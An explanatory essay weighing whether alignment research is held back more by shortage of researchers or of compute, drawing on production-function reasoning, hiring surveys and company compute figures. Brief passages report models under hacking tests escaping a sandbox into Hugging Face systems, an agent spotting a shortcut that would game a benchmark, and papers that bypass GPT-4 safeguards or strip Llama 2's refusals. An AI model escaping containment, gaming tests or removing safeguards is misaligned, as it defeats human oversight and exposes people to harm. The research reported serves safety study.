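# Is alignment research held back more by a shortage of researchers or of compute?

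## What it means for one input to limit research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as intended, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It is part of the wider field of AI safety research, which also covers robustness (sound behaviour in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities. Its main inputs are people's time and computing power, or compute, which researchers count in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour). People in the field disagree about which of the two is in shorter supply, and some think the main obstacle is something that neither more researchers nor more compute would remove. A funder with a fixed budget has to take a side when choosing between spending on salaries and spending on chips.

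Definitions of alignment vary. One common definition, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so most current work is limited to "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

### Three kinds of alignment work

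Some alignment research needs little more than people and time. In an essay on automating the field, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls research conceptual when it can't be checked by experiment or formal proof and can only be judged by thinking and arguing about it. Examples are describing how an AI system might go wrong, criticising methods that no one can test yet, and assembling the overall case that a system is safe. Mathematical theory is easier to check but needs similarly little equipment. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, conducts and funds such work in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, and runs experiments alongside it to see whether the results apply to real models.

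A second kind of work is experiments on small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its supervisor, a stand-in for the problem of humans supervising smarter systems. Their two models had about half a billion and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they chose these sizes partly to keep each training run under two hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, allowed each method a run of roughly 30 minutes on a single H200, a data-centre AI chip.

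Experiments on frontier models, the most capable in existence, can require resources that outside groups lack. The AI company Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, spend 60 hours trying more than 50 ways of fixing alignment failures in an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. That version had not yet gone through most of the company's alignment training, and an outside group could hardly have run the experiment unless Anthropic had given it the model. Experiments on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, would need far more computing. If ordinary pre-training produced models that secretly scheme against their developers, Carlsmith notes, researchers would have to try many other forms of it, and the work "could get compute-intensive fast". The Alignment Project, a grant programme through which UK AISI offers computing for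 experiments "beyond typical academic reach", suggests that university groups run out of chips long before that point.

Small experiments would settle much of the matter if their results always carried over to large models, but they only sometimes do. The methods in the study by Chen and colleagues kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger than those they were developed on, though the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their best small-model methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They thought the way they elicited the large model's preferences was a more likely cause than any basic limit. Both groups had to run the larger experiments to find out whether their methods carried over.

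### Production functions and the binding constraint

Economists describe how inputs become output with a production function, a rule that gives the amount of output for every combination of inputs. In its general form it is

Y = F(K, L),

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies the rule to AI research as a whole. New knowledge is the output, computers are the capital, and labour is the number of people employed in occupations relevant to AI research. The same equation makes sense for alignment, with the difficulty that Y is much harder to observe.

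The marginal product of an input is the extra output from adding one unit of it while everything else stays the same. An input has diminishing returns if each added unit raises output by less than the one before. The binding constraint is the input that would raise output most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed. One more researcher and one more GPU-hour are not comparable amounts, so the comparison needs a common scale. Equal percentage increases work for most purposes, but a funder would rather compare equal sums of money. The two scales can give different results if doubling one input costs much more than doubling the other.

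Suppose a group has 20 researchers and 10,000 GPU-hours a week, and each experiment requires one week of one researcher's time and 1,000 GPU-hours. The group has enough researchers for 20 experiments a week but only enough compute for ten, so it runs ten, and half of its researchers' time is wasted. Compute is the binding constraint because doubling it would double the output to 20 experiments a week, while hiring 20 more researchers wouldn't increase the output at all. Once the compute has doubled, researchers and compute are both fully used, and any further growth requires more of both.

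Now suppose the group finds that a smaller model can answer the same question in 100 GPU-hours. The original 10,000 GPU-hours would then cover 100 experiments, but 20 people can still run only 20. The group is now short of researchers rather than compute, even though nobody has left.

| Case | Researchers | GPU-hours a week | GPU-hours per experiment | Experiments a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
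| Researchers doubled | 40 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Compute doubled | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Cheap experiments | 20 | 10,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Cheap experiments, researchers doubled | 40 | 10,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Cheap experiments, compute doubled | 20 | 20,000 | 100 | 20 |

With these staff and chips, compute limits research when experiments need more than 500 GPU-hours each, and the number of researchers limits it when they need less. Real alignment experiments fall far on either side of that figure. At the half GPU-hour that Chen and colleagues allowed for training, 10,000 GPU-hours a week would cover 20,000 training runs, or 1,000 for each of the 20 researchers. A single attempt at a different form of pre-training, however, could use the group's whole allowance for years. A field can therefore be short of researchers for some kinds of experiment and short of compute for others at the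 same time.

### Replacing one input with the other

The example deliberately assumes a fixed recipe, so extra researchers cannot make up for missing chips. In practice they partly can, by planning more carefully, picking the one experiment out of five that is worth running, or getting more out of data they already have. Conversely, a group with plenty of chips can try every setting instead of having a researcher work out which one to try.

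The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a group can substitute between compute and people. It is the percentage by which the group would change its ratio of compute to people if their relative price changed by one per cent. If the price of GPU-hours halves relative to wages, a group with an elasticity of one doubles its compute per researcher, and a group with an elasticity of two quadruples it. The 20-researcher group has an elasticity of zero, so it keeps the same amount of compute per researcher, because its recipe allows no other ratio.

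A common production function with an elasticity of one is the Cobb–Douglas form, which *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* uses for AI research:

Y = A · K^α · L^β,

where A stands for general efficiency and the exponents α and β set how strongly output responds to each input. Let both exponents be one half, and start again from ten experiments' worth of output on 10,000 GPU-hours. A second 10,000 GPU-hours adds 4.1 to the output, a third adds 3.2 and a fourth 2.7. These are diminishing returns without any sudden stop. In this form, a given percentage increase in compute always has the same percentage effect, however much compute the group already has, so the binding constraint never changes hands as the inputs grow. It does change hands when the elasticity is near zero. Much of the disagreement about people and chips therefore comes down to this one number, and for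 AI research in general *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) arrived at about 2.6 under one set of assumptions and roughly zero under another.

### Serial and parallel work

Even with plenty of both inputs, a project can take as long as its longest chain of serial steps, meaning steps that each have to wait for the one before. Other steps are parallel, so people can do them at the same time. If a project needs twelve person-months of work, four serial and eight parallel, one person finishes in twelve months and two people in eight. A hundred people need a little over four months, and adding more can't reduce the time below four months.

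*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes another way research differs from manufacturing. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by repeating what it already does, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. Extra researchers help only to the extent that someone can divide the problem into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools for doing this parallelization technology, and proposes that effective research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the ability to use them in parallel. He thinks raw inputs have usually been scarcer in the past. He is writing about research and development in general, and says hardly anyone has measured how much research can be done in parallel.

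Some computation also has to happen in sequence, because many calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening a given sequence takes faster chips or other technical advances.

Duplication already shows up in alignment experiments. Wen and colleagues ran teams of nine AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) on the same problem. When they gave each agent its own research direction, the team improved faster and reached a higher score. When the agents chose for themselves, they soon converged on a few directions, so the team explored far fewer ideas than nine agents could have. Assigning the directions took almost no effort, which suggests that the limit duplication puts on a team is partly a management problem.

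### Labour made from compute

AI agents also make the two inputs harder to separate. An agent that proposes an idea, writes the code and analyses the result supplies research labour, but it runs on compute. Wen and colleagues describe theirs as a system that "turns compute into alignment progress". It costs about $22 per agent-hour, including experiments. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent alone at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers.

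The earlier group whose experiments need little compute has 20 researchers and 10,000 GPU-hours a week, and each experiment takes 100 GPU-hours. Its researchers run 20 experiments a week, which leaves 8,000 GPU-hours idle. If an agent can do a researcher-week of work for 200 GPU-hours, an agent-run experiment takes 300, and the idle compute is enough for 26 more experiments, or 46 in total. Doubling the human staff would then raise the total to 60, while doubling the compute would raise it to 80. Without agents, doubling the compute would have achieved nothing, because the group was short of labour. It is still short of labour, but buying chips is now the cheapest way to get more.

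This calculation assumes that an agent's week of work is as good as a person's and that experiments need little compute. At 1,000 GPU-hours per experiment, the human staff already had time for more experiments than the chips could run, and every agent would take compute away from experiments. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI research in general, better automation of coding likewise matters less and less as a project runs short of compute for experiments. The modellers also point out that a project with vast amounts of labour can get round this by moving to questions that need more thinking and less compute. Alignment may have more such questions than most areas of AI research because so much of it is conceptual.

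### Measuring progress

The argument so far assumes that output can be counted. In the worked example, output was the number of experiments, which are only a means to alignment progress. The available proxies for that progress respond to different inputs, so which input seems to limit research can depend on the proxy chosen.

Paper counts are the easiest measure to get, but they rise almost automatically with the number of people writing papers. They give a duplicate the same weight as a discovery. They also leave out most of what researchers learn from failure because, as Wen and colleagues point out, people typically publish only the ideas that worked. Citations give some indication of which papers others found useful, but they take years to accumulate and are influenced by fashion, and in a quickly growing field everyone's citations go up.

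Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, are quicker and more exact, but they can rise for the wrong reason. On the mathematics task that Wen and colleagues built, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. Using that shortcut would earn a good score without showing how to supervise a stronger model. Alignment scores may also rise simply because models improve at almost everything as they grow. UK AISI has therefore asked researchers for realistic alignment problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. Progress on such problems would be hard to attribute to general capability.

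Counting fixed failures comes closer to measuring what developers care about. Chen and colleagues took ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), and measured how much of the gap between an untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. Anthropic's summary of the study lists several limitations. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. A fix may have damaged abilities that the team did not check, and the team did not test whether the gains would survive heavy further training on other tasks. The count also omits failures that nobody has thought of yet, and finding those is a good part of conceptual work.

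The remaining measure is expert judgement, the only one that covers all three kinds of work, but experts disagree a great deal. In Carlsmith's experience, some people regard conceptual alignment research as practically the only kind that matters and others regard it as practically irrelevant. Panels drawn from these two groups would rate the same year's output very differently. Experts can also be wrong about their own specialty. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions that the human team had expected to fail.

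## The case that researchers are the scarce input

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in 2026, "Today's alignment progress is bottlenecked by human researchers". They had far more research directions that excited them than people to pursue them, so every hour a researcher spent on a well-specified problem was taken from "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment".

More chips would not relieve this kind of shortage, because someone has to use them to answer research questions. Researchers often want to know how a direction would turn out with a certain number of GPU-hours, or which details of a method matter. Wen and colleagues point out that answering these questions takes a lot of human effort, since in machine learning even the right idea fails until someone gets many other things right. A person has to choose the experiment, fix the code and decide whether the idea or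 the implementation caused a bad result.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in a 2023 post, "Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment", before Wen and colleagues built agents to relieve the shortage. He compared roughly 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. He thought few of the 300 were working on the hardest part of the problem, supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. As he understood it, OpenAI would gladly have hired more alignment researchers, but hardly any excellent ones were working on the problem. His figures are now out of date, and even then he didn't think more researchers would be enough, since he also wanted billion-dollar projects.

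Anthropic appears to be short of research labour, because Wen and colleagues spent compute to get more of it. That trade makes sense only for a group with more compute to spare than people, which describes a leading AI company but few university laboratories. A long list of untried directions doesn't by itself show which input is scarce, since a group short of chips would have one too. Wen and colleagues were also presenting a tool for the shortage they described, so their account calls for some caution.

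### What AI researchers said in 2022

The most direct survey evidence covers AI research as a whole. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States what held their projects back. The survey ran from late spring to July 2022. The team listed 27,172 authors from leading AI journals and conferences and 3,894 people in industry, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. If the team wrote to everyone on the lists, fewer than 2% answered. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey were academics.

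| Question | Talent or researchers | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the respondent's most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First use of a doubled project budget | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that it will drive AI progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

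The 90% in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because an input can be essential to a project without being in short supply. The budget question better indicates what limits research, because respondents said what they would do with more money. About half would first have hired researchers, programmers or engineers. But about 82% of the academics used on-site hardware that their institution had already paid for, which gave them a reason to spend new money on staff whatever limited their research.

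The last two rows support the opposite conclusion. When asked about the field rather than their own project, respondents credited compute more than any other factor for progress over the past decade. For the next decade, they ranked "more researchers in the field" last of five factors, well behind better algorithms (53%). These answers are compatible with the first two rows if projects lacked particular skills, which a larger field would not automatically supply. The question wording supports that reading, because the item that scored 90% was "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" and didn't mention the number of researchers.

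Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often because they lacked researchers than because they lacked compute. Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference between the two as reasons for revising a project already under way. In the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, although 43% had never turned one down for that reason. When asked to choose among forms of government help, 325 people picked grants, 268 picked compute and 148 picked technical staff.

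Heavy users of compute were more worried than light users about having enough of it, and the academics among them were the most worried. CSET also reports in its summary that heavy users more often made compute their top budget priority. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who like compute-intensive methods may end up in compute-intensive fields. One respondent described doing the reverse, saying, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. Someone who works like that will report no shortage of compute, because they have already avoided the projects that would need more than they have.

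It is doubtful how much of this applies to alignment. The survey covered all of AI research and closed a few months before ChatGPT came out and large language models took over much of the field. Gelles and colleagues identified language modellers as a group with unusual needs, but surveyed too few of them to draw strong conclusions. Alignment experiments now mostly use language models, so the people who run them probably resemble the worried heavy users more than the survey's average respondent. The survey is better evidence that people are the limit for conceptual and mathematical work and for small experiments.

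### Newcomers, engineers and people who can lead

There are plenty of newcomers to alignment research. The largest body of data on them comes from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a fellowship that places people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. Of these, 804 applied to particular mentors, the mentors ranked 189, and 126 (5.7% of all applicants) received offers. The theory track, whose work needs little compute, made offers to 36 of its 687 applicants (5.2%). Since that rate is no higher than the programme's overall rate, a lack of compute is unlikely to be what limits the number of places.

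Many research fellowships are harder still to enter, accepting fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring. They should still produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, but there are few advertised jobs for them. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 openings on 17 June 2026 at eight AI safety organisations, not including the frontier companies. About 6% of these, or roughly four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Organisations fill many posts without advertising them, so the count is only a rough guide to what they need.

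Employers say they lack people who can lead. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior staff who could supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. An organisation with no mentoring to spare hires only people who can work without it, and it must be confident in them. It most trusts recommendations from people who have worked directly with the candidate, which newcomers rarely have. Fewer newcomers then get the experience they would need to become mentors. These are impressions from interviews rather than measurements, but BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, gives much the same account in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The hiring managers it spoke to had most trouble finding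 people who could own and lead work independently.

There is a separate shortage of experienced engineers. At the frontier companies, putting a safety method into a product means improving one behaviour without damaging the model's coding or accuracy. The people MATS interviewed said that engineers typically develop the skills for this over years in industry, and that the companies usually fill such posts from their own staff. AI coding tools have made experience more valuable, since senior engineers notice bad designs by a model that junior engineers often accept. The organisations expected to need fewer junior engineers for technical execution within two to five years.

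MATS calls researchers who quickly run experiments on an existing agenda "Iterators" and those who create new lines of research "Connectors". The technical organisations MATS spoke to mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimenting. Wen and colleagues similarly think the bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without gaming them. If these predictions are right, the case for a shortage of researchers will increasingly depend on a small group with good judgement about what to work on.

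Some of the missing people aren't researchers. In its 2024 interviews, MATS found that technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted "Amplifiers", who manage and coordinate research, even more than Iterators. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports a survey by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in which the list of hardest people to find included chiefs of staff and people with policy experience, but no research roles. The survey covered many kinds of organisation, so it is weak evidence about alignment teams. Still, a group that can't find a good manager may be unable to use more researchers.

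### Mentors whom the programmes turned away

At the admissions stage, MATS was running short of places before it ran short of willing mentors, which does not fit neatly with a shortage of mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have room for 80. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) reports that MATS accepted 100% of mentor applicants in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026.

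Both accounts can be true. Mentoring a fellow for about three months, with help from the programme's staff, is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. Some of the mentors MATS turned down may also have had research plans that its reviewers did not rate highly. Still, the figures suggest that adding places would get more people trained, at least for a while, without more senior researchers.

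Kidd, who helps to run MATS, draws that conclusion. Applications from mentors were growing 50% a year and applications from fellows even faster, while the number of working researchers grew only 25% a year. At those rates, mentor applications would more than triple in three years, while the number of working researchers would not quite double. He thinks the main constraints are shortages of training programmes and of people willing to found organisations. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, because he founded an organisation himself.

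In the sharpest reply to Kidd, a critic said the typical MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. Half of them, the critic said, couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd called that claim incorrect and said that every measure of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had gone up. He agreed that the share of fellows with a strong Connector disposition seemed to have fallen, but thought their number had risen. On either account, the programme has become better at producing people who can carry out experiments, the work that employers expect AI to replace first.

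Most people who get into research fellowships do well. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people through its fellowship since early 2025. Over 65% of them have published work from it, and over 35% have joined the company. Programmes this selective would have good results even if they taught very little, so the figures don't show how the rejected applicants would have done. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills and 30 with strengthening their CV. The respondents were volunteers, and probably the more successful alumni, but their answers suggest that a fellowship partly serves as proof of ability a person already had.

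A funder who pays to train another experimental researcher also has to pay for a lot of compute. Each fellow in the next MATS cohort will get $24,000 of compute, which is more than the $19,200 stipend. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for compute, or $60,000 over a four-month project.

### Whether money or jobs are the real shortage

Employers who complain of a talent shortage may just be paying too little, and a field that turns away thousands of applicants might seem to need jobs more than people. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a founder argued that a lot of talent was going unused and that existing organisations were not growing fast enough to absorb it. MATS's interviews partly support this. At some larger organisations, internal headcount limits prevented hiring even though the teams clearly had the capacity to grow.

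The field as a whole has plenty of money. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main donor alone. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote on its behalf that for each grantmaker it doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time. While he worked at Coefficient Giving, his team regularly rejected or delayed proposals that were plausibly good enough because nobody had time to assess them. Muehlhauser was recruiting, and Hazell was urging people to consider the job. The grants they describe also pay for policy and security work, not only alignment.

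Many readers of Muehlhauser's post were unconvinced. One named five organisations, among them MATS and the AI evaluator METR, that he thought could make good use of another $10 million. Another complained that programmes publicly ask for more people, then tell rejected applicants that they would have been accepted if there had been funding. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation doing good work can still have a funding gap. It may want money from other donors, which is harder to get, its next project may fall below the funder's bar, or the funder may not have had time to review its accounts again. A research group can therefore be short of money in a field that has money to spare, often because there are too few experienced people to make funding decisions. Muehlhauser says that some new graduates have done well as grantmakers, but he can take on only so many before he needs more managers,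 which is the same limit that research organisations describe.

Neither explanation fits Anthropic well, since it can afford salaries that few other employers could match and hires from its own fellowship. Its shortage is partly a matter of priorities, because an AI company decides how many of its researchers work on safety and how many on capabilities. Anthropic could move some capabilities researchers to safety tomorrow. They would be able engineers and experimenters from the start, but they wouldn't necessarily know which alignment problems were worth working on.

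More money for salaries could create junior posts within months, and thousands of people are already applying for them. It would ease the shortage of senior researchers more slowly, because they take years to train. Organisations told MATS that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to show who can work independently. In the short run, a group that offers senior researchers higher salaries will mostly hire them away from other alignment teams, and the field gains only when they come from outside it.

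## The case that compute is the scarce input

The argument for compute starts from the claim that some alignment failures appear only in large models. Testing a fix for such a failure requires training or running a large model, and only a few companies can afford to do that at any scale. If all this is true, hiring more researchers outside those companies mostly adds people who can't run the most important experiments, and hiring more inside them lengthens the wait for chips.

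### Why some experiments need large models

A model has to be capable of something before it can do it against its developers' wishes. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Nobody could have studied that failure on a model with half a billion parameters, because such a model could not have broken out.

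The same reasoning applies to models that outperform their supervisors. OpenAI argued in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that current techniques rely on people's ability to supervise a model, and so won't work on models much smarter than people. Anthropic (2026) restated its view that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. Both companies build such systems and have an interest in the conclusion, and neither statement measures how many failures don't appear in small models. Researchers can study some failures without a frontier model, as Chen and colleagues did with deception and sycophancy in models of 14 billion parameters or fewer.

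Testing a fix usually takes more compute than observing the failure. A researcher can observe a failure by running a finished model, but has to train the model again to find out whether a new training method prevents it, and then train it several more times to compare settings. Studying a model's internal activity can also take a lot of compute. In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability researchers broke down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They thought that finding every feature would take much more compute than had been used to train the model.

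Research on frontier models also costs far more than the price of one training run suggests. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final runs that produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion or so went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs also took a minority of research compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

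If alignment is like the rest of AI research in this respect, finding a method that works will take several times as much compute as applying it. The figures also suggest that a safety team competes for chips mainly with other teams' experiments. A final training run frees its chips after some months, but a company can always find another capabilities experiment to run.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of a safety team running short of compute. In July 2023 the company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence. The new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to run it at scale. Compute would therefore have become the main input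 once the team had built the automated researcher.

The promise was for a fixed amount of compute, not for a fifth of whatever OpenAI had later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 total is about 21,000, or 1.2% of the 2025 total. The actual promise may have been larger, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

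*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said it never received anything close to 20%. It had an ordinary quarterly budget instead, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds, even though it was far below the promised level. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

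One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the 20% applied to each of the four years, would be spread out at 5% a year, or would come mostly in a large final instalment. OpenAI also said in its announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so some of the compute might have gone to work outside Superalignment. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, and his sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

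The arrangement lasted less than a year. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Most of Kahn's sources said that compute became harder to get after this, because the team had lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said compute had been hard to get from the start. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder and harder. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, and folded its work into broader research efforts. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, and they put more weight on testing models under development than on theory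 about future ones.

A refused request shows that a team wanted more chips, but not how much it would have learned from them. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would have been more than 800 H100-equivalents for each of the team's last 25 members, and it is hard to see how they could have used that many before they had an automated researcher. Still, one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had stopped the team's more ambitious ideas. Compute was the binding constraint on those ideas, though OpenAI had the chips and chose to use them for other things.

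### What the companies disclose now

Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. No comparable figure is public for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI.

Anthropic considers 6% a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as compute for safety classifiers (models that screen for dangerous material). The company also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share is a poor guide to total effort. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic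 details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research, so evaluators could check this figure more easily than most.

Safety's share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only the research and development done by AI systems. If safety's share of this work is twice its share of all research compute, safety research probably uses a lot of AI labour and few large training runs. That would fit a field with too few people and experiments that need little compute. One week at one company is weak evidence, though, and the low overall share could also mean that safety teams couldn't get chips for larger runs.

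Even 6% is a lot of compute at this scale. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If about half went to research and development, as at OpenAI, 6% of that half would be about 36,000 H100-equivalents.

OpenAI also uses compute for monitoring, which is separate from research. Its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to an OpenAI figure reported by Constantin. Monitoring helps to catch bad behaviour, but the figure is weak evidence of how much research OpenAI does into preventing it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. While that run was on hold, OpenAI tested its safeguards with smaller training jobs, so even a company with well over a million chips does some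 of its safety work below full scale.

Some people want to move compute from capabilities research to safety by agreement or regulation. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute and let an independent auditor check. In their illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%. Serving customers takes 32 of the 45 percentage points released, while non-capabilities research, which includes safety, grows only from 4% to 11%. The numbers are invented, but even a plan this drastic gives safety research a small part of the compute it frees.

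Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models where extra compute for safety research should come from. In his baseline, taking it from customers, with most of the shift early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Taking compute from capabilities research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. The size of the benefit depends on the assumption that compute for safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger. A sceptic about compute would dispute that assumption, so the result can't settle whether compute or people are scarcer.

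### The gap outside the companies

University groups and nonprofits work on a much smaller scale. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, set up a free cluster for them because many researchers outside industry couldn't afford to work with advanced models. In September 2025, CAIS said the cluster had 256 A100s, an older Nvidia chip that does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100.

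| Organisation | Computing power in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |
| CAIS cluster (256 A100s) | about 80 |

The company figures are Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, and they cover serving customers as well as research. They are uncertain, with a range for OpenAI of 1.25 to 2.19 million. But the half of OpenAI's compute that goes to research is about 10,000 times the size of the CAIS cluster, so no plausible error would make the difference small. The safety research share worked out above for Anthropic would be about 450 times the cluster. By November 2026, CAIS's *Compute Cluster* gave the size as only 80 A100s, or about 25 H100s. CAIS had also limited new outside applications to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences,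 a philanthropic funder.

The cluster has still supported dozens of papers. One showed an automated way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other systems. Another introduced a benchmark with 13 measures of ethical behaviour, including whether a system deceives people or seeks power. A third reported tests of a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. A broad assessment of how trustworthy GPT models are won a 2023 outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Some of the other papers, such as one on detecting Android malware, have little to do with alignment.

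Chips are also available to rent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading companies together probably used less than half. Denain and Wu assumed that an H100-class chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. At that price, $100 million, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to direct to AI grants in 2026, would rent roughly 3,800 to 7,600 chips for a year. Those chips would provide 50 to 90 times the compute of the original CAIS cluster, but under 1% of OpenAI's research compute. Funders could therefore end the shortage in universities for medium-sized experiments, though not for frontier training, so the shortage is partly their decision.

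### How much an alignment paper costs

Researchers who doubt that compute is the main limit can point to the many published studies that needed very little of it. The stated figures vary widely.

Gade, Lermen and colleagues used the CAIS cluster to make Meta's Llama 2 stop refusing harmful requests. They cut the refusal rate to below 1% for a few hundred dollars, and the result came up in US Senate discussions. Chen and colleagues' half-hour training runs would cost between $0.75 and $1.50 each at Denain and Wu's prices, or perhaps a little more because an H200 is a better chip. Listing all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features is at the other extreme of cost, and Anthropic's interpretability team didn't attempt it.

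The compute needed to study a problem can fall over time. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had access to the company's own models and chips, published a study in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Less than three years later, Wen and colleagues studied the same problem with two small models. Someone first had to find a small version of the problem worth studying, which took researchers' judgement rather than chips.

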